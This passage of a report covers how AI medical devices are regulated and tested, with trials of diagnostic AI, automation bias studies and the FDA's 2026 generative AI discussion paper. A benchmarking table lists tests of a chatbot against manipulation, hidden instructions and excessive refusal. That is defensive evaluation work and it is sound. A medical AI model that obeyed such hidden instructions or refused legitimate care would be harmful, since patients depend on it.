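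Neither team could distinguish a bad product from a closely monitored one. A maker may fix a faulty program in an ordinary update without calling it a recall, and Lee and colleagues could not count those fixes. Another maker may check its records carefully, find a minor fault and report it as required, and its product then appears in the data as a failure.

### Why a wrong prediction rarely becomes a report

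The FDA's main source on harm from devices already on the market has been a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must file reports, and doctors and patients can choose to. According to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. The deadline is normally 30 days, or five if the problem needs urgent action to protect the public.

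This works reasonably well for a pump that stops pumping, but badly for software that makes predictions. Suppose a clinic uses IDx-DR, which missed about one case in eight in its trial, to screen a patient who has the disease. The program clears her, and she loses some of her sight over the next few years. The label told the clinic to expect some misses, and nobody there saw the program malfunction. The specialist who eventually finds the damage may not know that a program looked at her photographs, and would have no particular reason to tell the FDA.

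Suppose the clinic buys a different camera and the program starts to miss one case in three. Each miss would still look like the ones the label allows for. Someone could detect the change only by giving a sample of patients a second, better test and counting the misses, and injury reports don't include that comparison.

Babic and colleagues list several failures of this sort. A model can be used on patients unlike those in its training data, the population can change over time, or the model can perform well on average but badly for one racial group. None of these fits the FDA's idea of a malfunction. The available report codes are also part of the problem, though perhaps a smaller part. The codes in openFDA, the agency's public data service, include "Break", "Battery Problem" and "Fluid/Blood Leak", but the most common one in its September 2026 data was "Incorrect, Inadequate or Imprecise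 Result or Readings". A wrong prediction could be filed under that code if somebody recognized it as wrong and thought it worth reporting.

The reports that do exist provide little information about AI. Babic and colleagues found 943 reports about cleared AI devices from 2010 to 2023, and 594 of them concerned two products, one that identifies microbes from laboratory samples and a home blood glucose meter that works with a phone app. Most of the complaints were about misidentified microbes and wrong glucose readings, which users can notice by checking against another test. Only two reports described deaths, both of people who used the glucose meter, and the family member who called the company did not blame the device in either case. The high counts don't show that these are bad products, because their makers may be more diligent about reporting.

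Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE and the safety notices of 18 European countries for each of their 903 devices, and found nothing for 826. Companies had recalled 43 of the devices, and 22 of those were among the 826. The search may have missed some reports because a name was spelled differently, but it seems that about half of the recalled AI devices had no earlier public report of the problem.

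Many reports also arrive late or incomplete, for all types of device. Babic and colleagues found that 73% of the AI reports they read lacked information on whether the reporter was a health professional, against 43% for devices in general. HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* describes a study of more than four million reports filed between 2019 and 2022. Manufacturers sent 71% of them within 30 days, and another 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. According to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, reports were late more often for high-risk devices (22.4%) than for low-risk ones (6.9%).

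BD, which makes infusion pumps, told MedTech Dive that its late reports came from a review of two million service records, which it did after an inspection in March 2020. Without an inspection, a company would have had fewer reports and looked safer.

*Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes another weakness, from a study published in November 2026. The FDA used to let some manufacturers report incidents in batches, as summaries. In 2019 it announced that it had ended the practice, but it kept granting exemptions without disclosing them. Of the summary reports the researchers examined, 57% identified no problem with the device or its use. Another 11% were filed as covering a single event when they covered several, which hid nearly 12,000 events. These figures also cover all kinds of device.

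In March 2026 the FDA launched a single adverse event database for all its products. It planned to move device reports there from MAUDE by the end of May, but The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026) still used MAUDE in mid-July. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) expects the new system to be much easier to search and adds that the duty to report has not changed. Easier searching will do little about underreporting.

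### Injuries in the operating room

In February 2026 Reuters published an investigation of injuries linked to AI devices, which Tuoi Tre News republished in full as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). The investigation's main case is TruDi, a navigation system that shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that the software would use machine learning, for instance to find the shortest safe path between two points.

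In TruDi's roughly three years on the market before that, the FDA received eight reports about it, one of them about an injury. In the next four years the agency received at least 100, and at least ten people were hurt. Most of the injury reports alleged that the system had given the surgeon the wrong location for an instrument. Fluid from around the brain leaked through one patient's nose, and a surgeon punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, which supplies the brain, and both have sued in Texas. One of the lawsuits alleges that the company was content with 80% accuracy for some of the new technology.

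Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that there is "no credible evidence" connecting the system or its AI to any injury. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed the product. The same surgeon, who had been a paid consultant to Acclarent, performed both operations that ended in strokes. His lawyer declined to comment, citing patient privacy and the litigation.

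The jump from eight reports to 100, roughly a ninefold rise in the annual rate, is alarming, but it doesn't show that AI made the device more dangerous. The investigation does not include how many operations used TruDi in each period. If sales grew quickly after the relaunch, reports would have grown too, and surgeons and lawyers may have become more willing to report problems after the first serious cases. Sinus surgery near the carotid artery is also risky without any navigation system. A protective order covers the court records that might show what the software displayed. For now, the case is a good reason to investigate, and a court may settle some of these questions.

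The reporters' other examples are milder. A report about Sonio Detect, which labels structures in prenatal ultrasound images, claimed that the AI had mislabeled parts of the fetus. The report mentioned no harm to a patient, and the owner, Samsung Medison, said that it indicated no safety issue and that the FDA had not asked for any action. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's implanted heart monitors had failed to recognize abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and told Reuters that the device had missed only one abnormal event, that no patient had been harmed, and that some incidents were problems with displaying data. Nobody outside Medtronic seems to have checked its review.

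Reuters found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the FDA's AI list, of which at least 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. A product on that list may be a large machine with a small AI feature, so most of the 1,401 probably have nothing to do with AI. The 115 are a better starting point, but they would leave out a missed diagnosis that the reporter never connected with the software. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, cite an earlier analysis of 266 reports on machine-learning devices, in which 16% described actual harm. They point out that such reports don't include how often people used the device, and rarely separate the AI from the hardware, the data transfer or the user. Without that information, nobody can calculate an injury rate from the reports.

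Five current and former FDA scientists also told Reuters that a unit of about 40 AI specialists, who tried to "break" the models that companies submitted, lost about 15 people to layoffs and departures in early 2025. Two former employees said that the workload of some reviewers had nearly doubled. A spokesman for the Department of Health and Human Services said that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to other products and is still recruiting.

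### What both sides can take from the record

Some findings hold up after these objections. The FDA authorized at least 218 devices whose makers stated that they had done no clinical performance study. Few cleared products have been tested in trials that measure what happens to patients, even allowing for a large undercount. Clinicians often cannot learn from the public summary how a product was tested or whether it works equally well for women and men. The evidence from the recall studies is weaker, but devices with no reported study are probably somewhat more likely to be recalled. Neither the recalls nor the injury reports can be used to determine how often AI devices injure people, so a low count is not reassuring.

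One argument for stricter review is that the FDA reviews the right products but clears them on too little evidence. Lee and colleagues propose requiring prospective tests on patients, or granting clearances that lapse unless the company produces confirming data. Abulibdeh and colleagues want trials with at least 2,000 patients after clearance.

People who think review adds little can cite the same numbers. They can argue that because a cleared product may have no clinical study behind it, a hospital has to test it locally anyway, just as it would have to test exempt software. Meanwhile, the company has spent months and paid a fee to show that its product resembles an older one, so they see little reason to extend that process to thousands of decision-support programs.

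To support the second argument, that review adds little, one would have to audit exempt programs in the same way and find that their makers had tested them about as well. Nobody has done this, and exempt programs leave too little public record to do it. The sepsis models allowed a comparison of only one pair of products, which favored the reviewed one on early testing. Reviewed devices may look bad in the audits partly because they are the only ones anybody can audit.

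## Trials up to 2026: does clinical AI help patients, and do clinicians catch its errors?

Makers have tested few of their cleared AI devices in trials that follow patients, and nobody has audited the exempt programs. Academic researchers have run some trials of both kinds of software. Others have tested what clinicians do when a program is wrong, which matters because Congress based the 2016 exemption on a clinician's ability to check the advice.

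### Breast screening in Sweden

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial compared that routine with one that used Transpara, a program that scores each examination from 1 to 10 and marks suspicious areas. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results for almost 106,000 women, randomly assigned to one routine or the other between April 2021 and December 2022.

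In an earlier analysis, radiologists using the program found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the usual double reading, and did 44% less reading, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper. But finding more cancers does not necessarily help patients, because some small tumors would never have caused trouble. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

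There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88. The planned test was whether the new routine was at most 20% worse than the old one. It passed narrowly, because the confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial therefore showed that radiologists could do much less reading without a large increase in interval cancers, but not that AI reduced them. Sensitivity was clearly higher with the program (80.5% against 73.8%), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

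Screening with the program found 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 surfaced afterwards. So most of the extra cancers would not have surfaced within two years. The next screening would presumably have found some of them, and others may never have caused harm. The expert panel is more positive and considers the extra detections a benefit, since most of the cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. It will take many more years to find out whether fewer women die.

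Transpara reads images, so it could never have qualified for the exemption, and the FDA has cleared it. The trial used version 1.7, and the company has since released version 2.1. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the two on older Norwegian scans. The new version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, against 87.1% for the old one, but did no better on interval cancers. A clinic that buys Transpara today therefore gets a slightly different program from the one tested in Sweden, and probably a better one. American clinics usually have one radiologist read each mammogram, so the Swedish saving in reading time would not carry over.

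### A language model in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship, see the patients, sometimes five or six an hour. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends what the officer has typed to OpenAI's GPT-4o whenever the officer moves on from an important field in the record. The model returns a color, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concerns. The officer may open or ignore a yellow notice but has to acknowledge a red one before going on.

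One officer, Vyonne Njeri, told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold (Michigan Public, *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, 2026). A yellow box prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. Through the stethoscope she heard the whoosh of a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. Njeri said the child would otherwise have gone home.

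Penda and OpenAI ran the first large study themselves. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Independent physicians who rated the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the tool group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because the tool prompts officers to fill in missing details, some of the "errors" it removed from the notes may have been gaps in the paperwork.

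Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomized trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, such as death or unresolved symptoms, as judged by experts. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the tool group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%).

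News coverage nevertheless reported a 23% decrease, which is the reduction in the odds of treatment failure with the tool after adjustment for clinic and officer. Clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups. One supplied 1,088 patients to the tool group and 401 to the other, while another supplied 90 and 585. The confidence interval for the adjusted result ran from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the results are compatible with a small benefit or none.

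Physicians graded 2,000 sets of notes and again preferred the tool group's diagnoses and treatment plans. But officers in both groups prescribed antibiotics correctly about as often, and those with the tool were no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure or malnutrition. The tool cost four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents.

Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, because treatment failures "are just too rare in primary care". This is a problem for anyone who wants regulators to demand proof that patients do better, because a general-purpose assistant helps a little with hundreds of conditions, most of which get better anyway. The model tested was already a year old when the trial began, and current models are far stronger.

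The FDA had no authority over a tool used only in Kenya, where the Ministry of Health, the Digital Health Agency and an ethics committee approved the earlier study. A company selling the same tool in the United States could plausibly claim the exemption, because the tool works from text, advises clinicians and gives reasons for its advice. The red alerts might disqualify it if the FDA judged that they left clinicians too little time to think.

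### A sepsis alert and its FDA clearance

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which monitors hospital records for signs of sepsis. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a 2025 review, describes a study of TREWS by Adams and colleagues that covered over 590,000 patient encounters. The in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Clears AI-Based Sepsis Detection System for Approval* gives the relative reduction as 18%, which implies death rates of roughly 15% and 18%.

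That would be a large benefit, but Adams and colleagues did not randomize patients. They compared patients whose clinicians responded quickly with patients whose clinicians did not. Quick responses are more likely on well-staffed wards and for patients with textbook symptoms, and both factors probably improve survival on their own. Statistical adjustment can account only for recorded differences. The study is good evidence that prompt attention to these alerts is associated with better survival, but weaker evidence that installing the system saves lives.

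Clinicians did at least use TREWS. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, they entered an evaluation for 89% of 31,591 alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of the ones they evaluated. At the hospital where the researchers interviewed staff, TREWS raised an alert only after a sign of organ damage, a change that clinicians had asked for.

There is little randomized evidence on machine-learning sepsis alerts. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only three of 11 studies looked at more than accuracy. One of the three was a randomized trial at a single center in Thailand, where 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group got antibiotics within an hour, against about 60% with usual care. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis, linked emergency department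 alerts to a 19% lower risk of death across 18 studies.

Bayesian Health, which sells TREWS, submitted it to the FDA in March 2025. The FDA (2026) cleared it on April 30, 2026, with Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore as the predicate. The evidence in the public summary is a test on 7,732 hospital encounters, 233 of them with sepsis according to physicians who read the charts. The program flagged 185 of the 233, a sensitivity of 79.4%, and its specificity was 89.5%. Bayesian Health had aimed for the confidence intervals of both to lie entirely above 80%, but the one for sensitivity began at 74.2%. The FDA cleared the device anyway, citing "the totality of device performance".

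Of the 1,895 flags, 221 (11.7%) were correct. Counting each encounter once raises the share to about 19%. The share is low mostly because the system monitored every patient, and only 3% of them had sepsis.

The summary does not cover deaths or how clinicians responded to the flags. The FDA asked how well the program agreed with experts, as it had for IDx-DR and ImmunoScore. So the sepsis product with the most encouraging evidence from patients passed FDA review because it agreed with experts, and a competitor without such patient data could pass the same way.

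### Why an accurate tool may not help

A test on stored patient data cannot measure the effects of using a program's output, because the patients' outcomes are already settled. For a patient to benefit, the program has to give the clinician new information while there is still time to act. The clinician then has to believe it and do something different, and the treatment has to work.

Clinical AI often fails before it can change treatment. Epic's first sepsis model picked out many patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis, and staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of its alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. The tool in Nairobi seems to have had more effect on care. Experts judged 92% of a sample of its red alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and the officers wrote better treatment plans, but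 there was no clear difference in patient outcomes.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases and let half of them consult GPT-4 alongside the usual references. The physicians with GPT-4 did not score statistically significantly higher on diagnostic reasoning than those without it. Yet GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who had only the usual references, so the physicians who could consult it mostly failed to benefit from it.

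Later results are more favorable. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews a second trial by Goh's team, in which physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about managing patients but took longer. It also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, in which doctors saw the AI's opinion either first or as a second opinion. Both arrangements beat ordinary references, but doctors with the model did not clearly outperform the model alone in either trial.

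In these written cases, somebody has already done part of the doctor's work by examining the patient and deciding which facts to include. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) partly meets this objection. It includes second opinions on emergency room patients at three points from triage to admission, and the model outperformed board-certified physicians there too. The study rightly concludes that prospective trials are urgent, because no patient's treatment depended on the opinions it evaluated.

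### When the program is wrong

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether clinicians catch a program's mistakes. They showed 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states written cases about patients who had suddenly struggled to breathe, each with a chest X-ray, and asked them to judge how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. The clinicians judged two cases without help as a baseline, then six with a model's predictions. For three of those six, the researchers used a model that they had deliberately given a systematic bias.

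Half the clinicians also saw explanations, which were images showing the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, these images revealed the biased models' reliance on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

| What clinicians saw | Change from 73.0%, in percentage points |
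|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no explanation | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model with explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered about two of the eleven points lost to the biased model. The confidence interval (−2.7 to 7.2) includes both no help and a moderate amount, so the experiment does not prove that explanations are useless. A heat map on an X-ray is also a poor explanation, because it shows which areas influenced the model but leaves the clinician to work out why relying on those areas is a bad sign.

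Language models explain themselves in sentences and can cite sources, which might help their users do better, especially users with some training. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

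Physicians who saw only error-free recommendations scored 84.9%, and those who saw errors in three cases scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. The other three cases were the same for both groups, so the loss on the cases with errors was probably about twice as large. The trial is small and recent (NEJM AI, 2026), but the effect is unlikely to be due to chance. Every participant had 20 hours of training, so the trial can't show whether the training helped.

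*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing the exemption's fourth criterion, under which a clinician must be able to review the basis for the advice. The program it tested, CORA, searches dermatology textbooks, guidelines and case reports and shows its sources next to its answer. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first unaided. They then saw CORA's answer, rated whether the sources supported it, and could change their own.

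Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA, and only one physician did worse with it than without. The sources were generally a useful guide, because CORA was right on 93% of the questions where a majority of raters found at least one supporting source and on 66% of the rest. But in 48 cases, CORA was wrong and the physician had started out right. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where a source seemed to support it.

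Those are small numbers, and the researchers did not control which answers appeared well supported. Perhaps the questions with plausible but misleading sources were harder. Still, it is hard to blame the physicians, who looked at the basis of the recommendation, as the statute intends, and thought it looked fine. *AI Consilium* mentions another study with a similar result, in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors.

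Jabbour's and Qazi's teams both planted errors in half of the AI-assisted cases. This helps show what happens when a program is wrong, but it is a poor way to estimate how much harm the program would do, because few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong half the time. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a trial of a model for reading lung tissue, gives a better idea of ordinary use. Pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with the model's help, and the model was wrong in 120 of them (2.3%). The help turned 477 wrong diagnoses into right ones. Accuracy fell in 32 cases, 12 of which met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer.

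So a pathologist using this model was about 15 times as likely to gain from it as to lose. Pathologists were still prone to automation bias, but the model made few errors for them to accept. A model that errs once in forty cases may also make its users less vigilant than one that errs in every other case, and a trial in which pathologists know they are being studied is a poor test of that.

### When the clinician is wrong to refuse

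Clinicians also reject good advice. In the Nairobi trial, the expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and the officers' responses to them. It considered only 42 of the alerts unsafe or inappropriate to any degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the panel judged their response unjustified in 716. The panel may have been too harsh, since an officer with the patient in the room can know things that aren't in the notes, such as whether the family can pay for a test. Njeri, who likes the tool, said that about half of its suggestions were useful to her and that the others were seldom wrong. Still, good reasons missing from the notes probably don't explain all 716 cases.

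Penda had seen this problem before. The first version of AI Consult gave feedback only when officers clicked a button, which they did in about 60% of visits. When the quality team audited 100 cases, it found many in which officers had ignored correct, usable advice. So Penda rebuilt the tool to run automatically and to block the screen for serious problems.

In the dermatology experiment, physicians began with a wrong answer in 171 cases where CORA had the right one. They accepted CORA's answer in 110 of those cases and kept their own in 61. The counts that Chanda and colleagues published are detailed enough to calculate how four ways of deciding would have done on the same 736 answers.

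| Who decides | Right answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician alone | 521 | 70.8% |
| Physician who sees CORA's answer and may override it | 608 | 82.6% |
| CORA alone | 644 | 87.5% |
| A perfect judge, who is right whenever either of them is | 692 | 94.0% |

Physicians who were free to override CORA scored about five points lower than they would have by accepting every answer. If they had been able to tell when it was wrong, they would have scored more than six points higher than by accepting every answer. The test used textbook questions with a fixed set of answers, which favor a program. The model behind CORA's answers, Llama-4 Scout, was also far from the strongest available. With a better model, the score in the third row would rise, and physicians would have fewer good reasons to override it.

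### Losing the skill to check

Clinicians who rely on AI for long enough may become less able to work without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined this in colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible polyps on the video as the doctor moves the camera. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, colonoscopy and breast screening are the areas where randomized trials give the strongest evidence that AI is beneficial. The 2025 study compared examinations that experienced doctors at four Polish centers did without AI, before and after the centers introduced it. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a polyp that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

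This would be a serious loss if it is real, because a missed adenoma can become a cancer. But the comparison was observational. The later patients may have differed from the earlier ones, and once the new equipment was available, doctors may have chosen different examinations to do without it. A few months is also rather fast for doctors who had done thousands of procedures to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive when the program was off, which would be easier to reverse.

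Results from the Penda clinics hint at the opposite. During the 2025 study, the share of tool-group visits in which the first response was red fell from 45% to 35%, and Korom and colleagues think the officers were learning from the alerts. The officers may have learned better medicine, or only which blanks trigger an alert. Nobody tested them with the tool switched off, so the two studies do not really contradict each other.

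### Is software safe because a clinician is in the loop?

In experiments so far, clinicians have caught some AI errors but missed others. When CORA contradicted a physician's right answer, the physician kept that answer about two-thirds of the time. Physicians did worst when the basis for the advice looked sound, so showing that basis, as the law requires of exempt software, does not reliably help them catch errors. Clinicians in Jabbour's study had less information for judging the advice and did no better.

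There are still good reasons to keep the clinician. The doctors in these experiments could not examine the patient, notice that the record belonged to someone else, or find out that the patient had stopped taking the pills. Doctors with a reasonably accurate tool also did better than doctors alone in most of the studies here, though mainly because the tool was usually right and much less because they caught its errors.

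Before trusting an exempt program, one would therefore want to know how often it gives bad advice, as well as how often doctors catch it. Suppose doctors catch two thirds of any program's errors. If a program gives bad advice for 20 patients in every 1,000, about 7 of them will be treated according to that advice. If it gives bad advice for 200, about 67 will be. The exemption does not depend on a program's error rate.

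## August to December 2026: the proposal to test generative AI the way clinicians are tested

There is no agreed way to measure how often a language model gives bad medical advice. On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on the problem, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It explores the idea of testing these products roughly the way doctors are tested.

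The paper is neither guidance nor policy. The FDA says it is not proposing to change how it regulates generative AI devices or telling companies what evidence to submit. It also leaves open whether it already has the legal authority for these approaches or would need a new law. The agency asked the public 26 questions and accepted comments until October 19.

The paper covers only medical devices, but the FDA did not explain which uses of generative AI make a product a device. The law firm Covington, in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), calls this a critical question for many developers. A company that sells doctors a chatbot as exempt decision support still has to rely on the January guidance.

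A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the responses would help the FDA develop future guidance. Covington thinks that could take months or years. The agency published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance followed years later. But it authorized the first change plans in 2020, so decisions on individual products may again set policy before guidance does. The FDA does not seem to have issued draft guidance by early December 2026.

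### The risk grid

The FDA would place each function of a product on a grid with two axes. One is how independently the function acts, from providing information that does not direct any action, such as a cardiovascular risk score, through advice that directs an action and action under a clinician's supervision, to fully autonomous action. The other is how bad it would be to rely on a wrong answer, from limited to severe.

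The consultancy Innolitics, which helps companies take such products through review, describes the FDA's examples in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026):

| | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Gives advice | Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Whether to go to the emergency room with chest pain; how to adjust basal (long-acting) insulin |
| Acts on its own | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

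Advice about insulin therefore counts as risky even though the program only produces words. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make the advice less directive. The FDA would also judge a conversation by where it is likely to go, since a chat that starts with general information can end with an instruction. Sending everyone to the emergency room also counts as a harm.

According to the law firm WSGR, a function's place on the grid also depends on who uses it. The same answer may be riskier when it goes to a patient than to a professional, or to a generalist than to a specialist. A program that only reports a measurement can still be risky if its users can't tell whether the measurement is right. Congress used the same idea in the 2016 exemption as a yes-or-no test of whether a clinician can review the basis for the advice, whereas on the grid it is a matter of degree.

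### An insulin chatbot takes the exam

Suppose a company builds a chatbot for adults with type 2 diabetes. Patients report their blood sugar readings, and a language model chooses their basal insulin dose. In UpDoc, a fixed formula applies a doctor's rule instead. The chatbot treats a disease and advises patients, so it is a device and cannot use the exemption. It belongs high on the grid because too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar, and few patients can tell whether a new dose is right.

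The company would first run "benchmarking", large numbers of tests without real patients. The FDA lists ten elements, and a company would use those that fit its product. The last element applies only to "agentic" products, which carry out multi-step tasks or use other software. The third column is an illustration and does not come from the FDA.

| Element | What the FDA would examine | A possible test of the insulin chatbot |
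|---|---|---|
| Recognizing danger | How fast it escalates; too much and too little escalation | A patient mentions shaking and confusion during a chat about breakfast |
| Staying in scope | Manipulation, hidden instructions, drift; refusing too often | A patient pleads for a larger dose than the product allows |
| Handling uncertainty | False confidence | Half the week's readings are missing |
| Clinical knowledge | Guidelines, interactions, special groups of patients | The patient has just started a steroid, which raises blood sugar |
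| Gathering information | Follow-up questions; settling on an answer too soon | A reading is low, and the patient has not mentioned skipping dinner |
| Arithmetic and measurement | Doses, units, implausible values | The patient types "10", which makes sense only in the units used in Canada and Britain |
| Communication | Plain language, empathy, automation bias | The patient has to repeat the dose back correctly |
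| Robustness | Repeated runs, rewording, long conversations | Testers enter the same case fifty times |
| Subgroups | Demographics, dialects, accents, literacy | Patients with strong regional accents read out their numbers |
| Agentic skills | Safe planning, noticing tool errors, human checks before irreversible steps | The glucose meter stops sending data |

The company would test the finished chatbot as patients will use it. A high score for the underlying model on a medical exam would prove little, because the company's instructions, safeguards and screens change how the product behaves.

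The company would have to fix its methods and passing scores in advance, and the graders would have to be independent of both the company and the model's developer. The FDA would apply the same rule to language models used as graders. It also recognizes that public question sets make poor exams because a model may have seen the questions in training, most models may already score near the top, and the questions may not reflect real patients. According to WSGR, the FDA asks whether outside organizations could keep test data secret, which would be closer to how medical boards handle their questions.

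The passing scores should come from the product's design requirements, but as device consultant Adrienne Lenz notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), the FDA does not discuss how a company should write requirements for a product whose outputs vary. The ten elements do not specify how many wrong insulin doses in 10,000 are acceptable, so someone still has to decide that.

### From the exam to real patients

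After benchmarking comes "clinical confirmation". The FDA describes five kinds, each more rigorous than the one before, and notes that a product "might not require a prospective clinical study in every case". For the insulin chatbot they could work like this:

1. **Retrospective evaluation.** The company feeds the chatbot the records of past patients and examines the doses it recommends.
2. **Shadow deployment.** The chatbot runs in a working clinic, but the company records its doses and nobody sees them.
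3. **Standardized patients.** Trained actors play patients and talk to the chatbot.
4. **Clinician adjudication.** Clinicians judge the chatbot's advice on real cases, sometimes without knowing where the advice came from.
5. **Prospective study.** Patients take the doses and the company follows what happens to them, sometimes in a randomized trial.

Only the last of the five could show whether the chatbot controls anyone's blood sugar, because in the other four nobody has to inject the dose it recommends. A record of past readings can't show what would have happened on another dose, since tomorrow's reading depends on the insulin a patient takes today. Clinicians can say whether the dose looks reasonable, which is useful for catching gross errors.

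Even a prospective study can miss a rare danger. If none of 300 patients has a severe drop in blood sugar, the true risk over the same period could still be about 1 in 100, or about 1,000 people among 100,000 users. The FDA acknowledges that some of these studies may not be large enough for the usual measures of effectiveness, and asks how companies should choose the number of patients.

It also discusses what the chatbot should be compared with. For some products it would be fairer to test the clinician and the program together, since that is how people will use them. Otherwise, the comparison could be with the consensus of a panel of clinicians, a typical clinician, or the care a patient would get without the device. If the alternative is waiting three months for an appointment while blood sugar stays high, a chatbot that doses a little worse than a specialist could still help. Digital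 Health Insights, a trade publication, points out that clinicians do not face a strict limit on errors, and that it is unclear how an "average clinician" standard would fit with liability.

### Less proof before sale, more checking afterwards

The most important question may be whether the FDA should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a product in return for closer monitoring once it is on sale. The company might repeat the benchmark tests on a schedule and after any important change, and watch for signs that patients, data or the model had drifted from the original conditions. Independent clinicians might review samples of real conversations. The FDA asks whether other AI programs could do some of this checking, and who would check those programs.

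Innolitics strongly favors the trade, which its representative proposed to the FDA's advisers in November 2024. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of the model on one group of patients, and that its cost can bankrupt a company before it has any revenue. Monitoring can catch failures that no earlier study would have predicted. Innolitics is paid by companies that would save money this way, but its argument is sound, though incomplete.

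The trade works better when mistakes come to light quickly. The insulin chatbot receives the patient's next reading within a day or so, and the company could count dangerously low readings across all its users. A chatbot that tells people whether a headache needs a scan may get no further information from them, and the conversations that clinicians sample for review will not include a diagnosis made six months later. The FDA's injury reports are a poor backup, as the record of AI devices already on sale shows. For a product like the headache chatbot, less proof before sale mostly means the first users take the risk.

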